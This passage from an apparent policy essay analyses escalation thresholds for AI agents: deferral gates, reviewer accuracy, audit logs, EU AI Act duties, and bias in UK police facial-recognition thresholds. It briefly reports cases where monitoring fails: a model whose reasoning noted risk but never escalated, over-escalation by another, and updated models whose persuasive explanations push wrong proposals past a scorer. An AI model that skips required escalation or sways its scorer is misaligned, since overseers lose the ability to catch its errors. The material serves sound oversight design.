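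Choosing the training reward also involves a judgement about which thresholds operators will set. A squared penalty on a model's confidence prepares it for operators whose thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as He and colleagues proved. Suppose a model reports 0.90 for an answer with a 0.97 probability of being correct, and 0.40 for one with a 0.55 probability. The squared penalty treats the second error as more than four times as bad as the first. But at a hospital with a threshold of 0.95, only the first error changes what happens, because it makes the model hand a person an answer it would otherwise have acted on.

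So an operator that relies on a model's reported confidence doesn't make the whole value judgement itself. An operator with labelled cases can make more of that judgement by recalibrating the reported confidence against its own definition of a right answer, but it can't change how the model ranks the cases.

The model's confidence report also shouldn't depend on the stakes. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) favours the view that higher stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, rather than lowering the degree of confidence. If a model reported less confidence because a patient's life was at risk, and the hospital also set a strict threshold for that reason, the risk would count twice.

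### What the developer can add

So far the developer's influence has been a side effect of building the model, but there are also two arguments for giving the developer influence on purpose.

A model trained to escalate can notice a hazard that nobody built the gate to score. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a heater and mentions that it caught fire. The refund is correct, so the scorer gives it 0.97 and the gate lets it through. But a person should hear about the heater before another one catches fire. The acting model has read the message and can stop, whereas the scorer estimates only whether the refund is right. A gate also covers only the actions that somebody has connected to it. DiSorbo and Ju point out that every time an agent calls a tool or commits a change, it implicitly decides not to ask.

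This is a good argument for letting the model stop, but not for letting its trained-in threshold decide ordinary cases of doubt, such as whether a receipt is genuine. Those can still go to the operator's gate. False alarms are acceptable if the hazard is serious enough. If missing a real hazard is 200 times as bad as having to do one review, a warning is worth reading whenever it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of being real.

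It is less clear how often trained models would catch such hazards. DiSorbo and Ju's main results don't cover dangers that nobody asked about, and the self-driving dilemmas that their models mostly escalated were hard to mistake for routine work. An operator should test the model on planted hazards before relying on it.

The other argument is that a trained-in minimum protects people from careless operators. Even if an operator sets its gate to 0, the agent still stops when it is very unsure. This protection exists only if the developer chose the minimum deliberately and tested it. The implicit thresholds that DiSorbo and Ju measured varied too widely and irregularly to look like a deliberate standard. With open-weight models, a careless operator can also remove the minimum by fine-tuning.

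If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, it can put the minimum in a gate instead of in the model's weights. The protection is then at least as strong, everyone can know the number, and the developer can set a different minimum for each kind of action. A minimum in the weights makes most sense for hazards that no gate scores.

### What happens after a deferral

Operators, developers and regulators who want a stricter threshold all assume that the reviewer will do better than the agent. Chatrath and colleagues make this assumption explicit. If the agent handles a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, the reliability of the whole system is

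R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

The value of h, the share of cases that reviewers resolve correctly, was assumed to be 90%, not measured. The agents got less than 90% of their accepted cases right at every threshold examined. With reviewers at 90%, no threshold could therefore bring the whole system above 90%. To reach a target of 85%, each of the 16 systems had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

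To show how much depends on the assumption, Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet the 76% target. With Claude Opus 5, which sent 22.4% of its cases to review, reviewers needed to be right only 69% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which sent 41.6%, they needed to be right 89% of the time. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% and would have missed the target even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen too few cases to make up for the agent's errors.

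Using a single figure for h also makes strict thresholds look better than they are. The cases an agent defers tend to be the harder ones, and reviewers have less time for each case as the queue grows. A team might get 95% of cases right when it receives 200 a week but only 80% when it receives 500.

| Threshold | Agent's errors | Cases reviewed | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
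| 0.75 | 35 | 200 | 10 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 500 | 100 | 105 |

The stricter threshold more than doubles the errors. To break even, the team would have to get 92% of the 500 cases right.

The drop from 95% to 80% is invented, but the direction is plausible. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. Abbas and colleagues cite evidence that both experts and novices rely too much on automated suggestions. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

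Only the operator knows how many reviewers will be at work next week and how much time each case will get. A developer that trains in a higher threshold can't hire anyone to read the extra cases. This is a strong practical reason to let the operator choose the threshold. But an operator can abuse that control by announcing a threshold of 0.99 and sending the deferred cases to one exhausted employee who approves them all.

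### A choice within limits

The obvious compromise is to let the operator choose within a range that the developer or the law sets. A minimum threshold raises costs for careful operators but protects people from careless ones. Suppose a careful operator's errors each cost only as much as 2 reviews, so it lets its agent act on all 1,000 cases. A careless operator does the same, although its errors each cost as much as 20 reviews once everyone's losses are counted. If reviewers are accurate, the total costs are as follows.

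| Minimum threshold | Careful operator | Careless operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 2,100 |
| 0.75 | 270 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 510 | 600 |

In this example, a minimum of 0.75 costs the careful operator 60 and saves 1,200 at the careless one. If all operators had equal caseloads, it would be worthwhile if at least about 5% of them were careless. Raising the minimum to 0.95 costs the careful operator another 240 and saves only 300 more at the careless one, so the increase would be worthwhile only if at least about 44% were careless.

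Jeffrey's objection to adopting the strictest standard for everyone is weaker here, because operators with more at stake can still set thresholds above a moderate minimum. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of action weakens the objection further. A developer or regulator could require a threshold of at least 0.95 for deleting records and set no minimum for correcting addresses. Claude Code already has nested limits like this for types of action, since a company's unconditional block overrides an engineer's exception.

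The limit should be on the error rate, which avoids two problems with a minimum confidence score. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier reached 95% accuracy at a threshold of 0.53, so a minimum of 0.90 would have made the operator review many answers that met the standard. A minimum would also do nothing about a scorer that gives 0.99 to everything. The error rate should include reviewers' errors as well as the agent's, or the company with one exhausted employee would comply. The limit should also apply to each affected group, as Abbas and colleagues propose.

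The operator can comply with a limit of this kind by raising the threshold, buying a better scorer, hiring more reviewers or giving the agent fewer kinds of work. A developer could not enforce the limit through training alone, because the error rate depends on the operator's cases and staff.

The developer is also an awkward choice to set the minimum. It might set it too high to protect its reputation, or too low to keep customers from moving to a competitor. A legal minimum would bind competitors too, but lawmakers know less about each kind of work and would be slow to change the numbers.

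The shortage of labelled cases also makes any limit on errors hard to check. A small operator may be unable to show that its error rate is below 1%, even if it is. It could pool cases with similar operators, provided the cases are also similar, or have people review every high-stakes action until it has enough evidence.

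## Audit, versioning and responsibility

After an agent wrongly refuses a loan or deletes the wrong record, an investigator will want to know what the escalation threshold was, who set it, on what evidence, and whether another value would have prevented the harm. The operator can record most of the answers as the agent works if the threshold is in an external gate, but if the model learned it in training, the investigator has to reconstruct them by experiment.

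### What a gate's log can show

For each decision, the operator should log the case, the proposal, the score, the threshold in force, the result, and the versions of the acting model and the scorer. The operator should keep a separate record of each change to the threshold, including the old and new values, the time, who approved the change, and the test results that supported it. Nobody who can change the threshold should be able to edit either record.

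Suppose the agent from the first section ran with a threshold of 0.75 and wrongly refused a loan with a score of 0.90. One such error doesn't show that the threshold was badly chosen, because whoever chose it expected about 35 errors in 1,000 cases. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 46. If the investigator finds 60 errors, the scores were probably too high for these cases, and the investigator then needs to establish when the operator could have noticed.

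The investigator can find out what another threshold would have done by applying it to the scores stored in the log. At 0.95, the gate would have deferred 300 more cases, including this refusal and 29 other errors. The stricter threshold would have required at least 10 more reviews for every error prevented. An operator who rejected that trade-off in advance may have been wrong, but the investigator can assess the decision using all of these cases rather than one error.

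### Where replay fails

Replaying a lower threshold is harder because the agent never acted on the additional cases that threshold would have let through. At 0.60, these would have been the 150 cases with a score of 0.70. If reviewers decided 100 of them and disagreed with the agent's proposal in 30, while the other 50 applicants withdrew, the agent could have made anywhere from 30 to 80 errors. Even if the reviewers were always right, the 50 withdrawn cases would have no decision to compare with the agent's proposal.

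Reviewers who see the agent's proposal first may go along with it, which makes the agent look better than it is. The operator can reduce this problem by having reviewers decide a random sample of deferred cases before they see the proposal. Some outcomes will stay unknown whatever the operator does. If a reviewer refuses a loan, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

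Replay is also of limited use for long tasks because an extra deferral changes what happens next. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong record in its twelfth action, which scored 0.91. A threshold of 0.95 would have stopped the deletion, but it would also have stopped the fourth action, which scored 0.93. A reviewer might then have redirected the agent, and the deletion might never have come up.

### Auditing escalation that training left in the model

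Without a gate, the investigator has no stored score to compare with another threshold, and has to run the model again on the same case and similar ones to count how often it escalates. The reruns require the same model version, instructions, tools and settings as on the day of the harm. An operator can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but depends on the developer to keep the old version of a closed model running. Operators of closed models should at least request a dated version rather than a name that always points to the newest release.

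The model's written reasoning can't replace these tests. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested two small models on 166 profiles of new employees. Company policy required a person to approve 43 of them. Qwen2.5 recognised elevated risk in its assessments but escalated none of the 43. An auditor who read only those assessments might have concluded that the model was careful. Llama 3.1 escalated all 43, along with others that didn't need approval.

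Qwen's decisions also varied between runs, with a stability score of 0.73, where 1.0 means full agreement, so a single rerun may not reproduce the decision under investigation. When Pacella and colleagues added an external rule that raised any decision below the policy's minimum, all 43 cases went to a person and the stability score rose to 1.0.

The rule also needs a different kind of evidence. If a model without the rule had escalated all 43 cases, a true miss rate of almost 7% would still have been plausible. With the rule, nobody has to estimate a miss rate for cases the policy covers, as long as the policy is correct and the agent receives accurate data. (The rule would not help with an unusual case that the policy's authors didn't foresee.)

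Operators also need to repeat behavioural tests whenever the model changes. Suppose the old version escalates 20% of cases and the operator wants to detect a rise to 25%, which would give reviewers a quarter more work. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of cases needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.20 · 0.80 + 0.25 · 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

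So the operator needs about 1,100 cases per version. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500. DiSorbo and Ju, who recommend measuring a model's escalation behaviour before deployment, used 250 scenarios per condition. With 250 cases per version, a comparison would reliably detect a rise from 20% only if the rate reached about 31% or more.

Running the same cases through both versions can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. If the new version escalates 7% of cases that the old one handled, and handles 2% that the old one escalated, about 280 cases are enough to detect the difference. This advantage shrinks if the same version often makes different decisions on the same case from one run to the next.

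Comparing versions case by case also reveals changes that an overall escalation rate can miss. Two versions may both escalate 20% of loan applications, but one may escalate the doubtful applications and the other the long ones. The operator should therefore check how often the agent would have been right on the cases that only one version escalated, and include in the comparison some cases that the agent must always escalate.

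### When a model update invalidates the gate

An update to the acting model can make an external threshold less effective even if the scorer stays the same. If the new model explains its refund proposals more persuasively, whether or not they are right, a scorer that reads the explanations may give 0.95 to wrong proposals that would previously have scored 0.80. More errors then pass the threshold, even though its value in the configuration file hasn't changed.

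The acting model, scorer and threshold need to be tested and released together. The operator can first run the new model alongside the old one without letting it act, and compare its scored proposals with known answers. If the threshold no longer meets the error limit, the operator has to change it or delay the update. The operator can't make this choice if the developer updates a hosted model without notice.

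### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties for high-risk systems to a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A bank that buys a finished loan-screening agent is usually only the deployer. A bank that builds its own agent on another company's language model is likely to be both, in which case it can't pass the provider's duties to the model's developer.

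After an amendment in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An agent that only handles refunds will usually not be high-risk.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to implement, or do both. A gate on the developer's servers is a built-in measure, and a trained tendency to escalate could be one too. A threshold the bank sets in its own gate is a measure for the deployer to implement, but the provider still has to identify the need for it before selling the system.

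Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the conditions that could affect it, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The article doesn't mention deferral thresholds. But a single accuracy figure would be of little use to the deployer of a system with an adjustable threshold, so good instructions would give error rates and coverage at several settings.

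Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that sends deferred loan decisions to one exhausted employee could therefore breach its own duties even if the provider's recommended threshold is sound. The deployer must also retain the logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

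These logs may not be enough for a replay. Article 12 requires the system to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation, but doesn't explicitly require it to record the threshold. For remote facial identification systems, the required minimum includes the reference database and the input data for searches that led to a match, but not the match threshold or the input data for searches that found nothing. An operator that recorded only this minimum could not work out what a lower threshold would have returned.

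### Could a new threshold make the operator a provider?

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk afterwards. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

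Suppose the provider tested thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95 and documented that deployers could choose any value in that range. Moving from 0.80 to 0.90 would then be a planned change and not a substantial modification. If the bank set the threshold to 0, which the provider had not planned for, nobody would review any loan decision, and that could undermine the required human oversight. A regulator could reasonably treat this as a substantial modification, although the bank might argue that it had misused a setting rather than modified the system.

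Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changing a gate's threshold uses no training compute, and fine-tuning a model to escalate differently would normally use far less than a third. But the 2025 guidelines concern the duties of model providers, so they don't settle when a loan-screening system has been substantially modified.

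The rule also gives developers a reason to document a narrow range of thresholds. Under Article 25(2), the original provider of a substantially modified system is no longer considered its provider, though it generally still has to cooperate with the new one. A developer that approved only a threshold of 0.90 could claim that a bank using 0.85 had taken over the provider's duties. The bank could reply that such a small change did not affect compliance, but it would need test results to support this.

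US banking regulators have left a larger gap. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI models but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A bank might therefore apply it to a small classifier that scores an agent's proposals, but not to the agent itself. The guidance is also not binding. According to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

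### A threshold raised and lowered by the police

British police search for unknown suspects by comparing a photograph with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. The system returns images whose similarity score is above a match threshold, and officers check them. Lowering the threshold gives officers more candidates to check, which is the opposite of its effect at an agent's gate. If no image scores above the threshold, the search produces no lead.

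The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing in England and Wales, supplies the system and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it. According to its written answer to Parliament, *Police* (2026), the department received initial findings of possible bias in March 2024 and ministers learned of them in October.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, then raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported from the council's documents that this greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches returning possible matches from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*,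 the policing inspectorate's 2026 report confirms both changes and dates the reversal to November 2024.

Responsibility for the setting is fairly clear. In March 2026, the Home Office told Parliament that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, and that the department issues no guidance on thresholds. The value itself is secret, and both the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what it was.

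The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the operational setting, the system would return the true match in over 99% of searches where the database contained one. The table shows results from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which scored one set of searches at five thresholds. In the table, a false positive is a search that returned someone when the person in the photograph was not in the database.

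| Match threshold | True matches returned | False positives, all | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

If the Home Office's figure comes from this test, the operational threshold was probably about 0.80 or lower.

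At a threshold of 0.70, false positives were about 5 times as common for Black women as for white women, and a search for a Black woman who was not in the database would return someone else 72% of the time. At 0.80, they were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. Raising the threshold reduces false positives for everyone but makes the remaining ones more unequal, so the ratio between groups is a poor guide to where to set it. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the system found only 83% of the true matches for Black men, compared with 99% for Asian men.

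In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes most false positives and loses 1.6% of the true matches. But the right threshold for operational use could be different, because the test used mostly good photographs of volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. Real searches may use blurred CCTV stills, which can lower the scores of true matches. The real database is also about 100 times as large, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

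The police would have to replay real searches with known outcomes to decide whether the reversal was justified. At the recent volume of about 25,000 searches a month, a drop from 56% to 14% would leave about 10,500 more searches without a candidate. The higher threshold would have spared officers work and kept innocent people out of investigations if nearly all of those candidates were wrong, but the police would have missed real suspects if many were right. The inspectorate found that both successful matches and false positives fell, but Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to say how much the searches helped. Inspectors also could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

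The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, in late 2025. By then, an organisation that kept its search logs for only six months would have deleted the logs from the weeks when the higher threshold was in place and from the period before it.

The same threshold may not suit the replacement algorithm, which comes from a different company. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds of different algorithms are not directly comparable. The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", so anyone checking that claim in operation needs to know which setting the police use.

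Police forces choose their own settings for live cameras that scan crowds. A Home Office source told PoliticsHome that the government keeps no record of these settings because forces already publish them on their websites. An investigator can rely on those pages only if forces also keep the old versions. The Home Office has also not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications, so there is no national error limit for judging a force's choice.

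### Who answers for a poor score

An adjustable threshold should make responsibility clearer, because someone chose the number and the operator can record who. A trained-in threshold may not have been chosen by anyone, since the implicit thresholds researchers have measured vary without an obvious plan.

But an adjustable threshold also gives the developer of a poor scorer an excuse. After any harmful mistake, the developer can say that a higher threshold would have stopped it. This is always true, because a threshold above 1 sends every case to a person. The excuse is valid only if some threshold would have kept errors within the operator's limit without giving the operator's reviewers more cases than they could handle.

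In the prompt-injection test described earlier, an operator using Jev would have had to review 84% of the inputs to stay within a 5% error limit. With a simple classifier trained on similar data, it would have had to review only about half. If an operator using Jev lowered the threshold because it couldn't review that many inputs, the developer couldn't fairly put all the blame on the setting. The operator would still have to explain why it kept using a scorer that failed its own test.

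Cognitec, which makes the current police algorithm, could cite the 0.85 row of the table to argue that the bias comes mainly from the threshold. The police could answer that the higher threshold made the system far less useful on real searches. Neither argument can be tested properly without outcomes for those searches. A record of who changed the threshold would not be enough to settle who was at fault.

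The legal duty can also fall on someone who doesn't control the threshold. In the Home Office's *Police* (2025), another written answer, the department calls itself the system's provider and says it commissioned the tests so that police forces, as users, could check they were meeting their equality duty. But one chief constable sets the threshold for all of them. A force that considers the false positives unacceptable can check candidates more carefully or make fewer searches, but it can't change the national threshold on its own.

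Blame can also pass to the reviewer. The Home Office stresses that trained users and investigating officers assess every possible match before the police act. But the inspectorate found that investigators didn't always corroborate matches, and about a third of officers surveyed were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identity. If an organisation relies on reviewers to catch errors that its threshold lets through, it is also responsible for their training and workload. An agent's operator should therefore log how many cases each reviewer had that day and whether they had the information needed to disagree with the agent.

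Developers and operators can settle much of the question of who is responsible for failures before deployment by agreeing on a set of test cases, a range of thresholds, and the error rate and coverage the developer promises at each threshold. If the agent misses those figures on the agreed cases, the developer is at fault. If the agent meets them but the operator chooses an unsuitable threshold, uses the agent for different work or overloads the reviewers, the operator is at fault. Failures on new kinds of cases will still be disputed, so the contract should specify who monitors for them and who can stop the agent.

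Such a contract helps someone who was wrongly refused a loan or wrongly investigated as a suspect only if they, or a regulator acting for them, can see the threshold and the test results. An operator may have reason to keep the exact threshold from people who would exploit it, as with a fraud check, but a regulator can inspect it in confidence.
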